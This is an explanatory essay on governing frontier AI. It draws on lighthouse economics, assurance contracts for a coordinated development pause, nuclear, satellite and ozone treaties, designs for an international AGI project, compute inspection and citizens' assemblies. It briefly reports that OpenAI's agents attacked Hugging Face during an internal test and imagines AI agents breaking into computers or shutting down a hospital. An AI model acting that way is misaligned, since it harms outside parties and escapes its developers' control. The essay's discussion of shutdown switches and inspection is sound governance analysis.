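A lighthouse helps even the ships that haven't paid for it, because its keeper cannot hide the light from them. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one for profit unless the state compelled ships to pay. In a widely used economics textbook, Paul Samuelson gave lighthouses as an example of a service that governments have to provide. In *The Lighthouse in Economics*, Coase (1974) complained that economists had used this example for more than a century without studying any lighthouses.

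Ronald Coase found that private individuals had built most of England's early lighthouses. Trinity House, the official body responsible for marking the coast, built none between 1610 and 1675, while private individuals built at least ten. Of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820, private individuals had originally built 34, and private owners or leaseholders ran 22.

Someone who wanted to build a lighthouse would collect signatures from shipowners who expected to benefit, then ask the Crown for a patent to build it and charge a fixed toll. A captain could sail past the light without paying, but when he docked at a British port, agents there, often customs officials, charged him by the ton for each lighthouse he had passed. Ships that never called at a British port used the lights for free.

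Building a private lighthouse was risky, but the rewards could be high. Henry Winstanley spent £8,000 building one on the Eddystone Rocks, off Plymouth, and collected only £4,000 in tolls before a storm in 1703 destroyed it and killed him. The owners of the Skerries lighthouse received £445,000 when Trinity House bought them out after 1836. Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide lighthouses, and that the government's role had been limited to establishing and enforcing property rights.

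His critics reply that the government's role was too large for the lighthouses to count as private. According to the Cato Institute, the legal scholar David Van Zandt found that they depended on government permission, monopoly privileges, and fees that the government made compulsory and collected. *Lessons of the Lighthouse* describes such arrangements as mixed. Shipowners need assurance that an operator won't suddenly raise its charges, and a government can provide it by fixing the charges and punishing anyone who departs from them. A later overview, *Lighthouses*, finds that the mix of private and public finance varied over time.

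The critics' argument is stronger, since a toll that a ship cannot refuse is closer to a tax than a price. But Coase is still right that one body can make people pay for a public good while another builds it.

The private system gave shipowners little say once the Crown had granted a patent. They complained to Parliament, where a committee reported in 1834 that the tolls taxed trade "for the benefit of a few private individuals". *Private Property, Public Interest, and the Role of the State* (2001) describes how pressure from shipowners, merchants and the radical politician Joseph Hume led the government to abolish private ownership in 1836 and put Trinity House in charge.

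Their complaints had some basis. Bogart, Dunn and colleagues (*Organizations and efficiency in public services*, 2022) compared lighthouses in the early nineteenth century and found that those under more private control charged higher fees and cost more to run. Those with more local representation and funding were the cheapest to maintain, which fits Ostrom's view that users should have a say. Trinity House may share the blame for the high prices, though. *The lightship in economics* (2018) argues that it limited competition by opposing private lightships (anchored ships that carry a light), and that the resulting prices later helped to justify nationalisation.

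### Pledges that bind only if others sign

The lighthouse owners needed a government that could make every ship pay. Nobody has that power over AI developers across several countries, so an arrangement that developers join voluntarily would help.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike at least six feet high to hold back a flood. A resident might refuse to help because he fears that too few others will turn up and his work will be wasted, or because he expects the others to build the dike without him. An assurance contract removes the fear of wasted work, because the mayor promises to start only if enough people volunteer. Crowdfunding websites do much the same when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

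Suppose five AI developers are each deciding whether to pause. A developer that pauses loses 3, but its pause gives each of the five a benefit of 1 by lowering the risk of disaster. A developer that pauses alone is 2 worse off (1 − 3). If all five pause, each gains 5 and loses 3, so each is 2 better off.

| Number of others that pause | Result of carrying on | Result of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
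| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

A developer does better by 2 if it carries on than if it pauses, whatever the others do. Without an agreement, none of them pauses, and each of the five misses out on a gain of 2.

A pledge that takes effect only if all five developers sign removes the risk of signing. A developer that signs gets 2 if the others all sign and 0 if any of them refuses. If it refuses, it gets 0 whatever the others do, because its refusal cancels the pledge.

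If four signatures are enough, developers are again tempted to free ride. The four that sign get 1 each, while the fifth gets 4 by staying out and would get only 2 by joining. All five would like to be the one that stays out, but if two try, the pledge fails. Lowering the threshold to three would be pointless, because three developers that paused would only break even.

Requiring all five signatures gives every developer a veto, however. Suppose one of them thinks the danger is exaggerated and values each pause at only 0.5. It would expect to lose 0.5 by signing, so it refuses, and the other four lose their gain of 2. If each of them paid it 0.2 to sign, everyone would be better off. But developers who knew that doubters got paid would have a reason to exaggerate their doubts.

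### Paying people to sign

A pledge that would benefit everyone can still fail because people expect it to. Tabarrok points out that if signing takes any effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too. His solution is a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises to pay the signers if too few people sign.

In the example, the organiser might promise 0.5 to each signatory if fewer than five developers sign. A developer that expects somebody to refuse now gains 0.5 by signing, and one that expects everyone to sign gains 2. Signing is better either way, so all five sign and the organiser pays nothing.

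Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) describes contracts that pay donors a bonus if too few others give to fund a project. In its example, a donor pays $80 towards something worth $100 to him. If his donation decides whether the project goes ahead, he gains $20 by giving when the others give, and he gets the bonus when they don't. The article reports that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that such contracts increase the provision of public goods.

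The bonus works less well when the organiser does not know what people want. If one developer privately opposes the pause, it will refuse to sign and the organiser will owe money to the other four. Tabarrok considers a large group whose members value a public good at anything from zero to some maximum, with every value equally likely. If the good costs nothing to produce, a profit-maximising organiser will require half the group to sign, and the contract will succeed only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, doubts that these contracts can raise much money in realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who are certain to value the good above some minimum.

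The bonus also doesn't stop free riding when the agreement needs only some of the developers to sign. If four signatures are enough and four developers have already signed, the fifth still prefers to stay out and collect a payoff of 4.

### What the five-developer example leaves out

Above all, the example assumes that everyone can tell whether a developer has paused. Once all five have signed, a developer that secretly carries on gets 4 instead of 2. To deter this, each could pay a deposit that it would lose if inspectors caught it cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit has to be more than 4. If they catch only one in ten, it has to be more than 20, or nearly seven times the cost of the pause.

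OpenAI paused in September 2026 and did not announce its restart until three weeks after it had restarted. Rivals that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have kept waiting for those three weeks.

The example also assumes that the five are the only developers that matter. If a sixth, in another country, carried on and reached the same capabilities a month later, each pause might be worth much less than 1. A developer about to release a model would also lose more by waiting than one that has just released one. And rivals who agree to hold back their products could break competition law unless the authorities approved the agreement.

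### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers resemble Ostrom's villagers in that they are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and each has a strong motive to notice if another cheats. In Valencia, the farmer waiting for the water was the best-placed monitor. A developer that had stopped its own training would be just as eager to know whether its rivals had stopped, so developers could jointly pay for inspectors and help choose them.

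But inspectors would have a harder job than Törbel's herdsmen. People can see a large data centre from the road, but they can't tell from there whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Someone would have to examine the computers' records from inside.

The boundaries are also less clear. Törbel could refuse to let a newcomer use the pasture, but developers that sign a pledge cannot stop a newcomer from training a model. Suppliers of chips and computing power might be able to, since a newcomer has to buy from them. A government could also collect fees through these suppliers, much as lighthouse fees were collected at ports from shipowners who could have avoided paying at sea. For example, it could add a small charge to very large purchases of computing power to fund inspections.

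The villages also had time to learn. Törbel's limit on cows has lasted more than four centuries, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause within three years. Ostrom notes that when rising wages made communal work more expensive, Swiss villages that needed unanimous agreement to change their rules adapted more slowly than the others. This suggests that unanimity may suit a single pause but would work poorly for safety standards that need frequent revision.

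Small first penalties may not suit a pause in AI development either. They work when a single breach does little harm, as in an ordinary summer in Castellón. During a severe drought in Shiwa, a Japanese village, one farmer who broke a dike to take water could have ruined his neighbours, so all the men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching each other, until the emergency was over. A pause meant to prevent a catastrophe is closer to the Shiwa case, because a single breach could do great harm.

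The Dutch handled this kind of danger better because they acted on neglected dikes before a flood came. A regulator that found weak security at a developer could similarly send in outside engineers and charge the developer for the repairs.

The biggest difference is who gets hurt. A Törbel family that voted to allow more cows would have less grass for its own, whereas a developer that votes to relax a safety rule gets much of the benefit while most of the harm could fall on strangers. Ostrom's principles show how users can protect a resource they all depend on, but they offer less help to non-users who have no say in the rules.

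### One authority or many

Some campaigners want the communities affected by AI to govern it directly, and many would replace the large companies' models with small ones that communities own. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* attributes this view to groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). A good argument for it is that a Kenyan who moderates violent posts for a living knows things about that work that an American researcher does not. DAIR has paid data workers in four countries to document their working conditions.

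The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI, replies that such schemes never settle who belongs to the community and have no protection against capture by an organised minority. The people who come to a public design session are mostly activists, academics and professional participants, since few others can spare an afternoon. Small communities would also still need somebody to fund their computers, set common standards and settle disputes between them.

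It prefers a polycentric system, in which many bodies with limited and overlapping powers each govern part of a field. A medical licensing body could refuse to approve treatment that relied on an unsafe AI tool, an insurer could charge doctors more for using it, and a hospital could decline to buy it. A developer would have to satisfy all of them, which is harder than winning over a single regulator. If one made a mistake, the others might catch it. Oncologists also learn how well a cancer tool works by using it, which a central regulator cannot do.

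The institute draws on Ostrom's later work on climate change. She argued that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty, because they would try different methods and learn from each other. Hospitals and universities could likewise start setting rules for AI before their governments agree on any.

Professional bodies are organised minorities too. One reader of the institute's essay points out that the communities Ostrom studied wanted both to use the resource and to preserve it, whereas taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe because they want to keep their jobs. Trinity House, for example, had expert members and official powers, yet for decades it opposed other people's lighthouses while building none of its own. Overlapping powers reduce this risk only if a developer or a patient can turn to another body when one abuses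 its position. If each body has a veto, the most self-interested one can block a useful tool for everyone.

The polycentric argument is strongest for AI products that hospitals, schools and companies choose to buy, and much weaker for what developers do before they sell anything, such as the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Cosmos Institute accepts that professional bodies cannot break up the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. It leaves states, acting alone or together, to secure the most powerful models and limit their most dangerous capabilities.

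## How states have jointly run dangerous or costly technology

Governments have shared control of dangerous or expensive technology. In 1946 they debated having an international body own the riskiest parts of atomic energy. Since then they have sent inspectors to count nuclear material, built a physics laboratory together, run a satellite business, and stopped making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Most plans for governing AI internationally borrow from one of these efforts.

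### The atomic plans of 1946

When the Second World War ended, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials expected other countries to catch up. Dean Acheson of the State Department asked advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, how to control the technology. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, shaped much of their answer.

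The advisers thought that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and own every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as making isotopes for hospitals. Any enrichment plant in national hands would be illegal, so inspectors would not need to judge its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would not gain a large lead.

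Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added severe punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the UN and relied on the veto for protection.

The two countries also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while its rival still had bombs under the American timetable, while the Soviet timetable required the United States to disarm before it could check whether the Soviet Union was arming. The UN's atomic energy commission approved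 the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

A softer line on the veto might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The dispute over timing is likely to recur in any deal where one side is ahead. A country that leads in AI would want to inspect its rivals before slowing down, but they would want it to slow down first.

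### Inspectors who own nothing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, sends inspectors to check countries' declarations of their nuclear material, but the countries keep their own reactors. Most countries accepted these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. If a country cheats, the agency's 35-member board can report it to the Security Council, where the same five states each have a veto.

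Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have a mixed record. In 1992 they found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. They learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then asked countries for wider rights to take samples and visit undeclared places, and most have agreed.

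President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. Inspection probably helped keep the number down. But countries such as Japan and West Germany needed a bomb less because the United States had promised to defend them.

### Sharing a laboratory and a satellite network

Twelve European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and richer members pay more. The founding convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results. In 2012 its researchers found the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades. CERN needed no inspectors because discoveries like this have no direct commercial or military use, so members had little reason to cheat.

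Like AI, communications satellites had both commercial and strategic value. In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T told regulators that it planned its own satellite network, which would have served mainly the busy routes between rich countries. The United States government wanted a network that also reached poor countries, partly to win them over in the Cold War. This led to Intelsat, an organisation through which member countries jointly owned a satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could manage very advanced AI, describes how Intelsat worked.

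Members put in capital, paid for their use of the satellites and received a return on their investment. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use, which was first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so these decisions also needed some European votes.

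The Europeans held about 31 per cent, so together they could block an important decision. But they could block decisions on budgets, contracts and launches for only 60 days. After that, the United States needed just 8.5 per cent more, which its three non-European partners could supply. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Countries had taken only two years to negotiate it, which Forethought attributes partly to the small number involved. They had also saved time by signing an interim agreement that left the hardest questions for later. As a result, the United States lost some control in 1973, when a permanent agreement limited it to 40 per cent of the votes and began to move management away from the American company that had run the system. Later, regional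 satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

The Europeans had accepted American control at first because they could not yet build a rival system. Their bargaining position would improve as their technology did, so they had reason to insist on a second negotiation. A country far behind in AI may not expect to catch up, in which case a promise to renegotiate in ten years would be worth much less to it.

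### The ozone treaty

In the 1980s, factories were still making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators and spray cans, although the gases damage the ozone layer that blocks ultraviolet light. Much like an assurance contract, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 would take effect only once it was ratified by at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's supply. Its members agreed to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Each new member therefore gave the remaining countries more reason to join, because they lost another supplier and customer.

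Poorer countries had used few CFCs and also wanted refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply with its limits, and since 1990 richer countries have paid into a fund that covers the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying a new one. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. If members cannot reach consensus on such a change, a two-thirds vote can bind everyone, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries.

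Countries report their own figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

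The Montreal Protocol worked partly because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes instead. AI developers have no substitute that does the same work without the danger.

| Design | Members | Votes | Funding | Inspection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch plan, 1946 (never adopted) | UN members | No veto over punishment | Never settled | By the Authority, which would also own the plants | Severe punishment |
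| IAEA, 1957 | About 180 states | One each, though a board of 35 takes many decisions | Dues, higher for rich states | Inspectors count nuclear material | Report to the Security Council |
| CERN, 1954 | About 25 states, mostly European | One each | Dues based on national income | None | Expulsion |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States and allies, then many others | Weighted by use | Members' capital and charges | None needed | Loss of the service |
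| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Nearly every country | Consensus, or a double majority | Rich countries pay into a fund | Countries' reports and air measurements | Limits on trade |

### Who can block a decision

Suppose five countries run an AI project together and have to decide whether to release a model. Country A paid for 52 per cent of the project, B for 20, C for 12, D for 10 and E for 6. The voting rule determines which of them can block the release.

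| Rule | What a release needs | Can A block it alone? | Who can block it without A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Three countries | No | Any three |
| Votes weighted by payment, simple majority | More than 50 per cent of votes | Yes | Nobody, even all four together |
| Votes weighted by payment, two-thirds majority | At least 66.7 per cent of votes | Yes | B and any two others |
| Double majority | Two-thirds of votes and four of the five countries | Yes | Any two |

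With one vote per state, C, D and E could release the model against the wishes of A and B, although they paid for only 28 per cent of the project. A would probably refuse to join on those terms. With weighted votes and a simple majority, A alone would decide, even though the other four states pay almost half the bill. Under the double majority, D and E can together block a release with 16 per cent of the votes, and A can still block one alone.

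A veto is cautious only if nothing dangerous happens while the decision is blocked. A country can use a veto to keep a model in the laboratory, but it can also use one to keep training going when others want to pause. A treaty could therefore require a double majority to release a model but let two or three countries order a temporary pause in training.

### Joint projects to build AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) sets out four possible bodies. A commission of experts would establish what scientists agree on about the risks. A governance organisation would set standards and might check compliance, as the IAEA does. A third body would develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. The fourth, a safety project partly modelled on CERN, would give researchers large computers and access to leading models. One objection is that the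 project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, though Ho and colleagues suggested that researchers could hold posts in both places. The commission has come closest of the four to existing.

Other proposals would have states jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and ban the most advanced training runs outside the project on their territory.

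The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give a model or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them, so if every share carried a vote, all nine together would have 67 per cent, barely enough for a major decision. But companies could own shares without voting, and at the start the founders might be the only voters. The United States would then have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. The main check on it would be the need for six of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

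A government with most of the votes and half the data centres could still ignore the rules and seize the project. Forethought proposes to deter this by giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. These measures would help most before a seizure, because a government that already had a working copy of the model and soldiers in the building might get round them.

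Forethought accepts that the design is unrepresentative and unjust because it leaves out most of humanity, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say. Countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models would receive cheap access, a small stake in the project and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that refused would lose that trade, as those outside the ozone treaty did. China could join but would not be a founder. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to avoid deterring China from joining.

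An international AGI project modelled on Intelsat might leak technology because it would have so many members. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that leaks would be hard or impossible to prevent, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. Forethought's answer is to limit full access to a small group of countries that already share intelligence, and offer the rest less. That makes leaks less likely but the project less international.

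The plan would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which could bring AGI sooner. Forethought would accept that risk in exchange for a lead long enough for the project to pause and restart. This trade-off makes sense only if the project actually pauses. The plan's examples of major decisions don't include pausing, so the United States might be able to refuse a pause on its own.

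A "CERN for AI" would put researchers from many countries in one publicly funded laboratory. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, objects that staff from all over the world, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make spying hard to prevent. CERN never had this problem because it publishes its physics. He also doubts that such a laboratory could keep up with companies, or that its existence would persuade them to stop. Supporters can answer the concern about speed by proposing to hire the companies, as Intelsat did. The only good answer to his doubt about stopping companies is a ban on rival projects, which would require governments to agree on far more than a laboratory. Bostrom grants that a CERN for AI could be fairer than a project run by one country, and easier for the great powers to accept.

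### Letting the world buy shares

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, prefers to build on existing companies. In his open global investment model, one or several companies develop AGI and people anywhere can buy their shares. The government of the country where a company is based sets safety rules and can stop it from training or releasing a model. The government also promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

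A company could issue several classes of share, all with a claim on profits but with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. Citizens of countries that accepted common rules for responsible AI might also be allowed to buy shares with more votes. Bostrom mentions 20 per cent as a possible limit on any one country's holding. He hopes that rival governments would feel less pressure to race if they owned part of the leading company, and that rich and powerful people everywhere would defend an arrangement they had invested in.

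He also defends the model as fairer than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. If only Americans owned AGI, in equal parts, it would be about 0.96, because 95.8 per cent of humanity would own none of it. Both figures are close to the maximum, so the comparison is evidence against nationalisation but only weak support for shareholding. At the value Anthropic settled at on its first day of trading, 1 per cent of the company would have cost about $13 billion, which Norway's sovereign wealth fund could afford but Malawi could not.

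Bostrom replies that people in poor countries would have even less influence over a closed American project, and that charities or governments could buy shares for them. His stronger point is that many governments would tax their citizens' dividends and could spend the money on people who own no shares.

Some critics object to an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in their view, have put everyone at risk. Bostrom answers that there should be a presumption against taking property from people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax extreme gains at higher rates. Others complain that the model lets companies do as they please. He replies that both the company and the government have a veto under the model, whereas a national project has only one veto holder.

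The two vetoes may not be very independent, since a government that taxes the company's profits also gains from a release. A foreign shareholder has no veto unless enough other shareholders join her. At Anthropic, even all the public shareholders voting together could not veto a release. Bostrom wants votes to spread along with profits, but founders have little reason to give up their votes.

He has historical grounds for doubting that governments would keep a treaty. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off, and the British had to develop a bomb themselves. An American law can override an earlier treaty, but the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so foreign shareholders could sue for compensation. However, compensation would not restore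 another country's say over how the model behaves, which may be what it cared about most.

Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard for that case. Several countries would regularly send coded messages to the data centres, and the computers would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, no single country could stop the project, but any six could stop it immediately, which a court could not do.

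### What inspectors would have to check

All these designs need a way to know what happens inside data centres. Nuclear inspectors can work much like accountants. If 500 kilograms of enriched uranium went into a plant, 470 came out and 28 are still there, somebody has to explain the missing 2 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Uranium also gives off radiation, and enriching it takes large, specialised plants.

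The weights of an AI model are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so inspectors can't detect the theft by checking that the original is still there. The copy gives off no radiation and can fit on equipment small enough to carry. Inspectors would do better to count chips, because few factories can make the most advanced ones and a data centre with 100,000 of them uses as much electricity as a sizeable town.

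Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained the model. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the recorded training to see whether they produced the same snapshots.

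Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a developer used 2 per cent of its chips for secret training, and checking a chip always revealed such use, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. But they would have no chance of finding chips in a building they did not know about. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared.

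Any limit on chips would also go out of date. If better methods doubled what a chip could achieve each year, then two years from now 100,000 chips could do what 400,000 do today. Countries would need to lower the limit regularly, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did with theirs, though they might have months rather than years to agree.

Checking only training would miss some of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of existing models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Inspectors would also have to see how developers test their models, what those models are allowed to do inside the company, and whether the model in use is the one that passed the tests. Developers and their governments would resist, because inspectors who saw more could also steal more.

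The atomic planners of 1946 proposed making it illegal for any country to own a dangerous nuclear plant, so that inspectors would not have to guess a country's intentions. A ban on large private data centres would simplify inspection in the same way, but it would also shut down the machines that hospitals, banks and film studios rent, a much greater sacrifice than giving up plutonium required of anyone.

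### Talks between governments in 2026

The United States and China are a long way from letting each other's inspectors into their data centres. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two countries would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly the same, except that the Chinese one used the ordinary term.

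Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had moved to tighten limits on China's access to AI technology. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump said minimal safeguards would be good, but when a journalist asked what that meant, he answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

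Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. An unwritten promise is hard to rely on because nobody outside either military could see a breach, and the two governments might not agree on what counts as taking part. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

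The incident channel is more practical, but a government that doesn't require companies to report incidents might have nothing to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on and assign technical staff to the job. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger.

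Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. Even so, a communication channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents accidentally shut down a hospital in Shanghai, a quick call might stop Chinese officials from treating it as an attack.

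The United Nations General Assembly includes nearly every country but cannot compel them to act. In August 2025 it created a panel of 40 scientific experts to summarise the evidence on AI without telling governments what to do. The panel is much like the commission that Ho and colleagues had described. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

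That vote shows the strengths and limits of giving each state one vote. The country with most of the leading developers lost heavily, but its companies did not have to change anything as a result. The small countries that won gained a forum where they can question the large ones, which neither the talks in Shenzhen nor a project with nine founders would give them. Governments speak for their citizens in that forum, so a citizen who disagrees with her government would be more likely to be heard in a global citizens' assembly.

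## How citizens' assemblies are drawn, informed and run

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Choosing decision-makers by lottery, called sortition, goes back to ancient Athens. Each year the Athenians drew a council of 500 from men who had volunteered, 50 from each of ten tribes. They picked jurors by placing citizens' name tickets in rows of slots in a stone, then using black and white balls to decide which rows would serve. Women, slaves and foreigners could not take part.

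Modern organisers draw members from the whole adult population, and sometimes include teenagers. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report that governments, museums, pension funds and others have held more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events. They write for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes assemblies, but accept that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

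### From invitation to report

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage of the assembly, and most other assemblies follow similar steps.

The Federal Statistical Office picked 7,000 addresses at random, and the organisers wrote to all of them. About a tenth of the recipients, 734 people, filled in an online questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them were willing to take part for four days. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers by lottery, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. If someone could not come, the organisers drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers.

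On the first day the members agreed on rules for their discussions, such as sharing speaking time fairly. They heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second day they questioned more experts, split into small groups to list the most important issues, and voted on the results. Two weeks later they cut the list to five issues and assigned each to a separate group. On the last day the groups drafted proposals. All the members debated these and voted where they disagreed, while an editor changed the wording on a large screen in front of them.

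Small groups give people more time to speak. If 40 people share an hour equally, each gets 90 seconds, but in a group of eight each gets seven and a half minutes. A facilitator can also draw out quiet members and stop anyone who talks for too long.

The Swiss organisers asked an open question about what people hoped for and feared from AI. An assembly that has to settle a dispute also needs to hear from experts who disagree. Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* describes how Irish politicians, who had long avoided the subject of abortion for fear of alienating voters, passed it in 2016 to an assembly of 99 citizens chaired by a judge. Over five weekends, the members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. An assembly on pausing AI might similarly hear from a researcher who expects a catastrophe, another who thinks the danger is exaggerated,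 and a doctor who wants the next model for her patients.

### Who gets a seat

Organisers want an assembly to resemble the population, but some groups volunteer more readily than others. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 40 seats, and only 200 of them have no degree. If half the population has no degree, the organisers might reserve 20 seats for people without one. Each volunteer without a degree then has a 10 per cent chance of a seat (20 out of 200), while each graduate has a 2.5 per cent chance (20 out of 800). A lottery without quotas would give every volunteer a 4 per cent chance, but about 32 of the 40 members would be graduates.

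A second quota makes the problem harder. Suppose 20 seats must also go to people under 40, and only 200 volunteers are under 40, half of them without a degree. The organisers might start by drawing 20 people without degrees, about 10 of whom would be under 40. They would then need 10 young graduates to fill the second quota, leaving 10 seats for the 700 older graduates, who would each have only a 1.4 per cent chance of being chosen.

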